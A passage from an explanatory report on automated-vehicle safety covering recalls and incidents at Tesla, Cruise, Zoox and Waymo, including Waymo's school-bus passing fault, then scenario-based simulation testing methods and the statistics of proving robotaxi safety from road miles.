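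A separate investigation concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, where perception clearly failed. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The cars have a function meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, it gave no alert or gave one too late. Tesla updated the function, but analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

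The alert's sensitivity is a design choice, and a more sensitive alert would warn more drivers whose cameras have a clear view. Tesla also chose to stop using radar, which works better than cameras in fog.

### Moving with a person on the ground

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 6 metres.

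Clearing the lane after a minor collision is usually sensible, but a vehicle should stay still if someone may be under it. According to Cruise's recall report, the software mistook the crash for a side impact, and its rules then required the car to pull over. The immediate error was therefore in perception, but Cruise had also chosen a design that let the car move after a crash without establishing where the person was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them still after a crash like this one.

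Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, found a related fault in 2025. A stationary or barely moving Zoox car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but it would not help someone who had fallen next to the car without being hit. Because the software no longer registered the person, the fault does not suggest that Zoox ranked progress above that person's safety.

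Prediction can fail in a similar way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* describes Zoox cars that could predict with too much confidence that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would enter their lane. If the vehicle stopped instead, the Zoox car might already have planned around the wrong path and be unable to react in time. Reordering the car's priorities would not have corrected the prediction.

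### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's encounters with school buses are the clearest public example of an automated vehicle giving priority to the wrong objective. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

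Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and illegally pass the bus to get out of the way.

The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the intentions of others. The software then began to classify the cars as blocking priority vehicles in situations where it previously had not. The flawed priority had been harmless while the predictions rarely triggered it. Engineers who tested only the new prediction software could easily have missed the problem, because it arose from the combination of the new predictions and the existing priority.

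Waymo updated its vehicles so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

The company also argued that the cars' sensors still worked fully as they passed the buses. Working sensors reduce the danger but don't remove it, because they can't detect a child hidden behind a bus. The law makes drivers wait because such a child may run out.

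Violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

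At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

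Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the car acted on a human assistant's false answer. But Waymo had chosen to make that answer decisive. It could instead have had the car keep waiting whenever the car's own detection suggested active signals, though the car would then have blocked traffic if the detection was wrong. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't include how the car's own software had classified the lights.

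The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Until it or NHTSA publishes more, nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the later violations came from the car's priorities, perception errors or mistaken remote advice.

### Slowing down without stopping

A public document may reveal little about a vehicle's decision, as Waymo's flood recall shows. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on higher-speed roads.

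Stopping on a fast road risks a crash from behind, while driving into deep water risks losing control. Waymo may have ranked the risk of a crash from behind too high. The software may also have estimated that the water was probably shallow, or it may have had no rule for stopping in this situation. The report does not establish which explanation is correct, and its field for the cause is blank.

While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars would face the conflict less often. Such a restriction is reasonable when engineers don't yet trust the car's decision, but it doesn't help a car that encounters a flood that wasn't forecast.

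A second recall, in June 2026, seems to have had more to do with perception. Waymo's cars could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed, so Waymo updated the software to detect when a car is in such a zone and to avoid entering one. Waymo resumed motorway service nine days after it began the update, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

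Too much caution also causes problems. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, dark traffic lights caused Waymo cars to freeze and block other vehicles. A developer that responds to every recall by making its cars stop more readily will cause more blockages like these.

### How fast to drive past a school

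On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison is narrow because it starts when the child appears and assumes the human driver was approaching at the same speed. The conflict between making progress and being ready for a hidden child arose earlier, when the car chose its speed.

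By Waymo's figures, a car approaching at 15 mph and braking just as hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might well have driven at that speed or slower. The car may therefore have reacted better than a person would have, but still been going too fast. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at these times, including whether they obey speed limits.

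### What developers disclose

Recall reports are among the most specific public statements of priorities, because American manufacturers must describe both the defect and the remedy. But they usually reveal one priority at a time, and only after something has gone wrong. Waymo's school-bus report, for example, gives the current ranking of two aims, but not how either ranks against the risk of being hit from behind, or how long a car will wait for a bus whose stop arm is stuck.

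Other statements are vaguer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* records that Zoox found 62 cases between August and December 2025 in which its cars crossed a lane line "unnecessarily" at or near junctions. In one, the car stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. "Unnecessarily" implies that Zoox considers some crossings necessary, perhaps including one to pass a broken-down van, but readers would need Zoox's definition of "necessary" to know which.

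Regulators sometimes learn more than the public about how vehicles resolve conflicts. UNECE requires makers of driver-assistance systems to tell the approval authority how they prioritise one assistance system over another. Makers must tell drivers about capabilities, limits and operating modes, but they don't have to disclose these priorities to them.

Companies set some priorities outside the vehicle's software. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses carry students, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company argued that its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers. It may be right, but testing the claim requires comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass a bus per encounter, and the district's count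 of more than 10,000 human violations a year is not enough to make that comparison. Either way, Waymo decided that continued service was worth the remaining risk, and that decision would not appear in any ranking of rules inside the car.

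## Testing behaviour in scenarios and simulation

Waymo learned from cars on public roads that its software sometimes ranked getting out of the way above waiting for a school bus. A developer can look for such faults earlier by testing how the software behaves in chosen situations, usually simulated ones. The European Commission calls these situations scenarios and requires manufacturers to select three kinds. Nominal scenarios involve ordinary driving. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or limits of the system, such as low sun glaring into a camera. Failure scenarios involve a broken component.

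### Building a test

A test starts from an abstract scenario, such as "a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car". In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used this scenario to test Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system that the University of Tartu runs on a Lexus. They gave it three parameters: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how far away the car is when the pedestrian sets off. Picking one value from each parameter's range gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. For example, the car might be doing 40 km/h when a pedestrian 25 metres ahead steps out at 1.5 metres per second.

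The test also needs a criterion for passing. Here the car failed if it came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. This is crude. A car that creeps past 90 centimetres away fails, but one that brakes violently and stops 1.1 metres short passes, as does one that never sets off. In tests of a motorway planner called FrenetiX, the researchers also counted a run as a failure if the car ended more than 2 metres from its goal.

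A test that checked only for collisions would pass a car that squeezed past the broken-down van with 30 centimetres to spare. To test the choice between passing and waiting properly, someone has to set a minimum clearance and a maximum wait and decide which matters more. The planner's designers have to make the same decisions, so if they also write the test, it will repeat any mistake they made.

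### Why nobody can test every combination

If each parameter can take ten values, three parameters give a manageable 1,000 concrete scenarios, but ten give 10 billion. At 10 seconds per run, simulating all 10 billion would take about 116 days on 10,000 simulators working in parallel. It would take about ten years at 320 seconds per run, the time the more detailed simulator took in Sorokin and colleagues' motorway tests.

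That covers one abstract scenario and one version of the software. It could still miss failures, because a grid that steps the pedestrian's starting position from 20 metres to 25 will skip a fault that appears only between 21 and 24.

### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as built, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in dark clothing. This subject largely overlaps with "operational safety" in EU law. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

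| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car waits behind a van on a straight, clear road | Fog hides the van until the car is too close to stop |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float that nobody has tested but the car would handle | Waymo's school-bus fault before anyone noticed it |

For known hazards, the developer can change the software, add a sensor or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), then test again. The developer must first find unknown hazards, by searching in simulation or by driving in real traffic. The standard doesn't require the developer to eliminate either kind, but the developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

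A software update can also make a previously safe scenario hazardous, as happened with the school buses. A developer therefore has to repeat old tests after each release, including tests of functions it did not mean to change.

Nobody can count unknown scenarios, but the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, gives a rough idea of how often new ones will turn up. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 encounters at random from traffic, and 20 of them are each the only one of their type. Then about 20 in every 10,000 future encounters will be of types missing from the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides encounters into types, and it doesn't show which new types will be dangerous.

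### Searching for failures

Optimisation concentrates runs on the scenarios that seem closest to failure. The software marks each run as a pass or fail and also gives it a continuous score, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues started with 20 well-spread combinations of parameters and kept those with the worst scores. They then made new combinations from these, for instance by taking the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's starting distance from another and changing both slightly. If one run leaves 4 metres between the car and the pedestrian and another leaves 2, both pass, but the search explores more scenarios like the second.

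In three hours, this search found an average of 76 failures in 360 runs of the detailed simulator. The search targets the crossings that Autoware Mini handles worst, so this failure rate of about a fifth is not an estimate of how often it endangers pedestrians. Many of the failures resembled one another. When the researchers grouped the failures found by all the methods they compared, this search's failures fell into only 60 per cent of the groups.

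Optimisation can also waste time on unrealistic cases, such as a pedestrian who sprints, stops dead and sprints again. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure. At each step of a run, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as the pedestrian speeding up or a 30-centimetre error in her measured position. The algorithm receives more reward for more likely disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures using the most likely disturbances it can.

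Suppose a collision can result either from five disturbances in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, or from a single disturbance with a probability of one in ten million. If the five are independent, their combined probability is one in 100,000, so the algorithm ranks that sequence higher. Engineers would usually want to fix the more likely failure first too. But the result is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities, such as how often real pedestrians change pace, which someone has to estimate.

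### Estimating how often failures happen

To estimate the overall probability of failure, a developer can sample scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, and count the failures. The random variation in the count is roughly its square root, so an estimate with a relative error of 10 per cent needs about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, this takes about 100 million runs. At 10 seconds each, they would take 28 hours on 10,000 simulators and more than three years on ten. This is still far fewer runs than the grid needs, because the number of runs doesn't grow as parameters are added.

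Importance sampling further reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose pedestrians step out very late in one crossing in 100,000, the car hits a tenth of those who do, and it never fails otherwise. The developer runs 2,000 simulations and makes the pedestrian step out late in half of them, which produces about 100 failures. Late steps are now 50,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure is weighted by 1/50,000. The estimated failure rate is 100 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 2,000, or one in a million, with the same 10 per cent error as 100 million ordinary runs.

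The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the car also failed in one ordinary crossing in a million, the true risk would double, but the developer would almost certainly not see such a failure in the 1,000 ordinary runs and would report a precise estimate that was half the true risk. The estimate would also be too low if pedestrians stepped out late more often than the developer assumed.

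Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that basic questions remain open, including when to stop testing and how much risk is left at that point. In their models, neither scenario tests nor counting miles on the road is always better.

### ScenicRules

The tests above each check one or two requirements. ScenicRules, which Chang and colleagues released in February 2026, checks a car's behaviour against a whole rulebook. Its rules fall into seven groups. By default, safety-critical rules rank first, followed by rules on keeping to the correct part of the road, safety-enhancing rules, predictability to others and precautionary measures, with progress and comfort last.

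The benchmark has 200 common scenarios. Each includes two other vehicles, and half also include a pedestrian. The researchers chose them to represent all the combinations of manoeuvres and positions that their software could generate. In the set with pedestrians, each of the 3,132 combinations they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of seven attributes. The scenarios cover these attributes well, but the attributes do not include weather or children hidden from view.

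Another 27 scenarios recreate near-accidents from collision reports that companies filed in California. A language model turned a summary of each report into a program, which people then corrected. Each program contains ranges, such as a speed between 7 and 10 metres per second, and a search algorithm chose 30 concrete scenarios per program.

Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving systems. One uses hand-written rules to steer along a given path, and the other is a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulator.

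| Scenarios | System | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Hand-written | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrian | Hand-written | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Hand-written | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Hand-written | 98.0% | 0.265 |
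| | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The percentages count every run that breaks any rule, so passing another car slightly too closely counts as much as hitting it. The error value is more informative because it accounts for the rules' ranking. A broken rule with three rules below it adds 2³, or 8, which is more than those three could add together if they were strictly ranked (4 + 2 + 1). The total is scaled so that breaking every rule gives 1. By this measure, the learned system did slightly worse in common scenarios and much better in near-accidents.

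One scenario shows why the ranking matters. The car was going straight across a junction when an oncoming vehicle turned left in front of it. In one run the car failed to give way and crashed. In another it swerved and avoided the crash, but ended up off the road surface and on the wrong side. The car broke several rules in both runs, and counting them would not show that the crash was worse.

The error value ignores how badly the car breaks each rule, so a scrape and a fatal crash add the same amount to it. Neither system resembles the software in a commercial robotaxi. The results are evidence that the benchmark finds failures, but they provide little evidence about cars in service.

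### Testing obedience to traffic law

The method China presented to the UN drafting group is much closer to an official driving test. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security developed it, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, China is applying it in its Level 3 vehicle pilot project. The institute sorts the 12 driving tasks into clusters for safety, operation and interaction, with an average of about 33 criteria per task. Simulation can cover many variants of each task, closed sites let testers use real sensors without endangering the public, and road tests add unscripted traffic.

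Writing a criterion is often easier than testing it. *LawBreaker* (2022) could express 37 of 40 relevant provisions for vehicles in China's traffic regulations as formulas, but the simulators of the time could test only 21. It could also express all 12 provisions for motorways, but the simulators could not test any of them.

Recent results suggest that research systems obey traffic law poorly. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a competition in China in which 20 automated vehicles from research institutions drove on real roads while software fed them virtual traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on marked crossings. The organisers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the result does not show how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic.

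In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a car succeeds only if it obeys the sign being tested and reaches its destination. Requiring both prevents a car from passing by ignoring the sign or by stopping at it forever. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases. One likely cause of this low rate is that many of these planners learn from recordings of human drivers, which contain few cases where a particular sign determines what the driver should do.

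### Whether the simulator is right

A car may pass a test in simulation that it would fail on the road, which gives the developer false confidence, or it may fail only in simulation, which is a false alarm. False confidence is usually worse, because a dangerous fault stays in the car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving, and recommends that researchers report how often each error occurs.

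To show that a simulator is credible, a developer must first state what it is for, such as testing whether a car brakes in time for pedestrians in daylight on dry roads. The developer then runs the same scenarios in simulation and with a real car, and compares the sensor data, the car's movements and the pass or fail results. Finally, the developer must justify relying on the simulator in conditions that the comparison didn't cover. UNECE's guidelines recommend both the comparison and the justification. If the simulator or the driving software changes, some of this evidence may no longer apply.

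The comparison between simulated and real tests has to include the pass or fail result, because how noticeable a flaw is doesn't show whether it will change that result. Unrealistic clouds probably won't change when a car brakes. But if the simulator delivers sensor data 50 milliseconds too early, a car at 50 km/h can start braking about 70 centimetres sooner, which could turn a failure into a pass when the criterion is one metre. Only 61 of the 235 studies took measurements in more than one of four areas (sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three covered all four.

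A simulator may also be credible for only one purpose. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, checks manufacturers' simulations against physical tests but allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that passing therefore doesn't show that the car's perception is reliable.

### What simulated sensors get wrong

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured the gap between simulated and real driving using a model car on an indoor track and simulated copies of the car and track. In the harder layout, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, a modular system failed four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones. If the true failure rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so the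 counts alone are weak evidence of a difference. But when the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions, it passed every run in both settings. The failures on the real track had come from perception, and the simulated sensor data was too clean to cause them.

An end-to-end system showed the opposite mismatch on the same layout, passing all five real runs and failing all five simulated ones. It had learned from real camera images taken in that room. In a different room, it failed all three real runs and passed all three simulated ones. The same simulator thus produced both false alarms and false passes for the same network, so a developer couldn't correct for the gap just by requiring a larger safety margin in simulation.

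The simulated car also moved differently, travelling 30 per cent further than the real one at the same throttle. The researchers removed this error by driving the real car while feeding it simulated sensor data, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs in the first room. When they kept the real sensor data and drew virtual obstacles into it, both systems failed as many times as they had in the real tests. This suggests that errors in the simulated sensor data mattered more than errors in the simulated motion. The tests used a model car indoors, without rain, glare or traffic, so the size of the gap between simulation and reality could be quite different on a road.

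Realistic images are not enough for a good test either. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) rebuilt recorded street scenes in 3D. When networks only had to predict a trajectory from each image, they did about as well on the rebuilt scenes as on the real ones. But when a network's own decisions moved the car and determined what it saw next, its errors grew quickly, which a test on recorded images would have missed.

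Developers can compare simulators with one another much more cheaply than with a real car, but this only partly solves the problem. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in a fast, simplified simulator and a detailed one. The two gave the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. They agreed mostly on easy scenarios that the car passed, and both reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios. When another vehicle cut in front of the car, six searches with the fast simulator found no failures that the detailed one confirmed, whereas searches with the detailed simulator found about 129 each.

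SimFusion trains a classifier to predict when a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree, and uses the fast simulator only then. It found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. But when the researchers checked a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20 per cent failed in the detailed one. A developer could use this method to find faults, but its passes do not prove that a vehicle is safe.

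*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in three simulators. This filters out failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it may also discard a real failure that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce. If all three simulators leave out the spray behind a lorry, their agreement doesn't show how the vehicle would drive in the rain.

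### What simulated road users get wrong

The simplest way to simulate other road users is to replay recorded ones, but they don't react to the car. Suppose a human driver waited behind a van until an oncoming motorcyclist had passed, and an automated car in the replay sets off three seconds earlier. The recorded motorcyclist rides on as before and hits it, although a real one might have braked. If engineers instead program every motorcyclist to brake promptly, the same manoeuvre looks safe, and the car may pass a test it should fail.

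Networks trained on recorded traffic can make simulated road users react in more varied ways. However, matching the recordings doesn't show that they will react realistically when the automated vehicle does something the recorded human driver didn't do, which is when realism matters most for the test.

How other road users react to an automated vehicle is hard to measure on real roads. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that the same people never meet at a junction twice in the same way, and that controlling the traffic artificially could endanger others. To measure how motorcyclists react when a car crosses a solid line too early, testers would have to keep sending cars into their path. They can collect near misses from ordinary traffic instead, but these are rare, and each records only one rider's reaction to one car.

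## What miles on the road can prove

Driving on public roads avoids the doubts about simulators, because the sensor data and the other road users are real. But serious crashes are rare. In the first half of 2026, American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). A test fleet could therefore drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than the average human driver.

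### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet's deaths occur at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). If it does so, we can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any r for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Because e^(−3) is almost exactly 5 per cent, the highest rate we cannot reject is about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, applied this to the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover them. (Some crashes kill several people, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, and a bound on fatal crashes would take slightly more miles.)

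At the latest rate of 1.02, the requirement rises to 294 million miles, because safer human drivers set a higher standard. The requirement also depends on who counts the deaths. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12, which would require 267 million miles.

These figures assume a perfect record. At the 2013 rate, one death raises the requirement from 275 to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating that it is safer.

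A car that is much safer than human drivers needs far fewer miles to show it than one that is only slightly safer. If its death rate were a fifth of the rate for human drivers, it would have an 87 per cent chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, few enough to show that it was safer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Google's project became Waymo, whose cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace they cover 294 million miles in about 17 months. But they drive those miles with passengers on public roads, so the public takes the risk before the evidence is available.

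### When the software changes

The 3/n bound assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. One release caused Waymo's cars to start passing stopped school buses, and miles driven before that release were no evidence about the new behaviour.

A cautious assessor could count only the miles driven by the current version and restart the count with each update. If Waymo's whole fleet ran one version for six weeks without a death, it would cover 24 million miles. The upper limit on the death rate would then be 12.5 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the human rate.

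Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them by release would leave too little data on each, that studies of earlier safety technology also pool different versions, and that it assesses each release separately before putting it on the road. These are good reasons to pool for measuring the whole service's effect on safety, but they don't make the pooled figure evidence about the newest release.

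Injury crashes provide faster feedback. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have about 90 of them over 24 million miles, while its cars have averaged about 16. If a new release doubled that to 32, Waymo would probably notice within the six weeks its cars take to drive that far, but a rise to 20 would look like chance.

### What earlier evidence can add

A developer usually knows something about a car before it reaches the road, for instance from simulation or earlier models. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the road test, and updates it with the miles driven.

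The choice of prior can reduce the required miles without adding any evidence. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that several published calculations use Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero. This cuts the requirement to 176 million miles.

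Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a variant of conservative Bayesian inference, a more careful method. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the other 10 per cent on a rate just above the human one, because miles without a death are weaker evidence against that rate than against any higher one.

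With this prior, the assessor would need 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the car is safer than human drivers. An assessor who started at 50 per cent would need 300 million miles, and one who started at 95 per cent would need none. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the initial confidence, which somebody has to justify by other means.

Results from earlier versions of a car may be weak evidence that the current version is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car in which a separate safety subsystem guards against errors by a learned core. When the core changes, the failures that the subsystem must handle change too, so it may not be as effective as it was with earlier versions.

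### One failure in a billion hours

Developers of life-critical systems such as flight controls face a much stricter standard, traditionally a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can establish that a system meets it. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies continuously would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

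Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the extrapolation reached the required reliability, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

The second shortcut is redundancy. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures should occur roughly once in 10 billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours instead, a century of testing would probably not reveal any, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In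 an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

Testing cannot establish that such software is extremely reliable, even if it is. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

The safety record of human drivers is an easier standard to meet than the one for flight controls. Human drivers' rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 4 million hours at an average of 25 mph, and a large fleet can test itself against that rate in service. To show that it met the flight-control standard, with fewer than one death in a billion hours, the fleet would need to drive 3 billion hours without a death. At their present pace, Waymo's cars would take about 360 years to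 do that.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo's public data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, scaled to the same distance.

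| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals here account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for error in the human benchmark rate, which they treat as exact.

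The results for injuries and airbag deployments are based on enough crashes that chance cannot explain them. The result for serious injuries is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent.

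Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta. In an earlier update, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company said that its cars had no such crashes there and that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet just as safe as that driver would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison because it had too few miles there.

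Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and peer-reviewed journals published their results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The peer review of those papers does not cover later updates. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations, but outsiders depend on Waymo for the number of miles.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's vehicles with human drivers using liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The claims data are useful additional evidence, but they are not fully independent because Waymo took part in the study.

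*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among crashes that have happened, so it does not need mileage. If automated cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at junctions, for example, junction crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes. This comparison can corroborate the pattern in Waymo's results, but it cannot establish how often the cars crash.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

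Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It counts them in a category for crashes causing serious injury or death, and at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. The upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none were fatal, and 2.9 if three were. Both limits are above the national death rate of 1.02. That rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, since it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

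Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths. The company simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, this makes a lower death rate likely. But the result depends on the simulator, and it provides little evidence about deaths from faults that human drivers don't have.

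### Whether the human benchmark is fair

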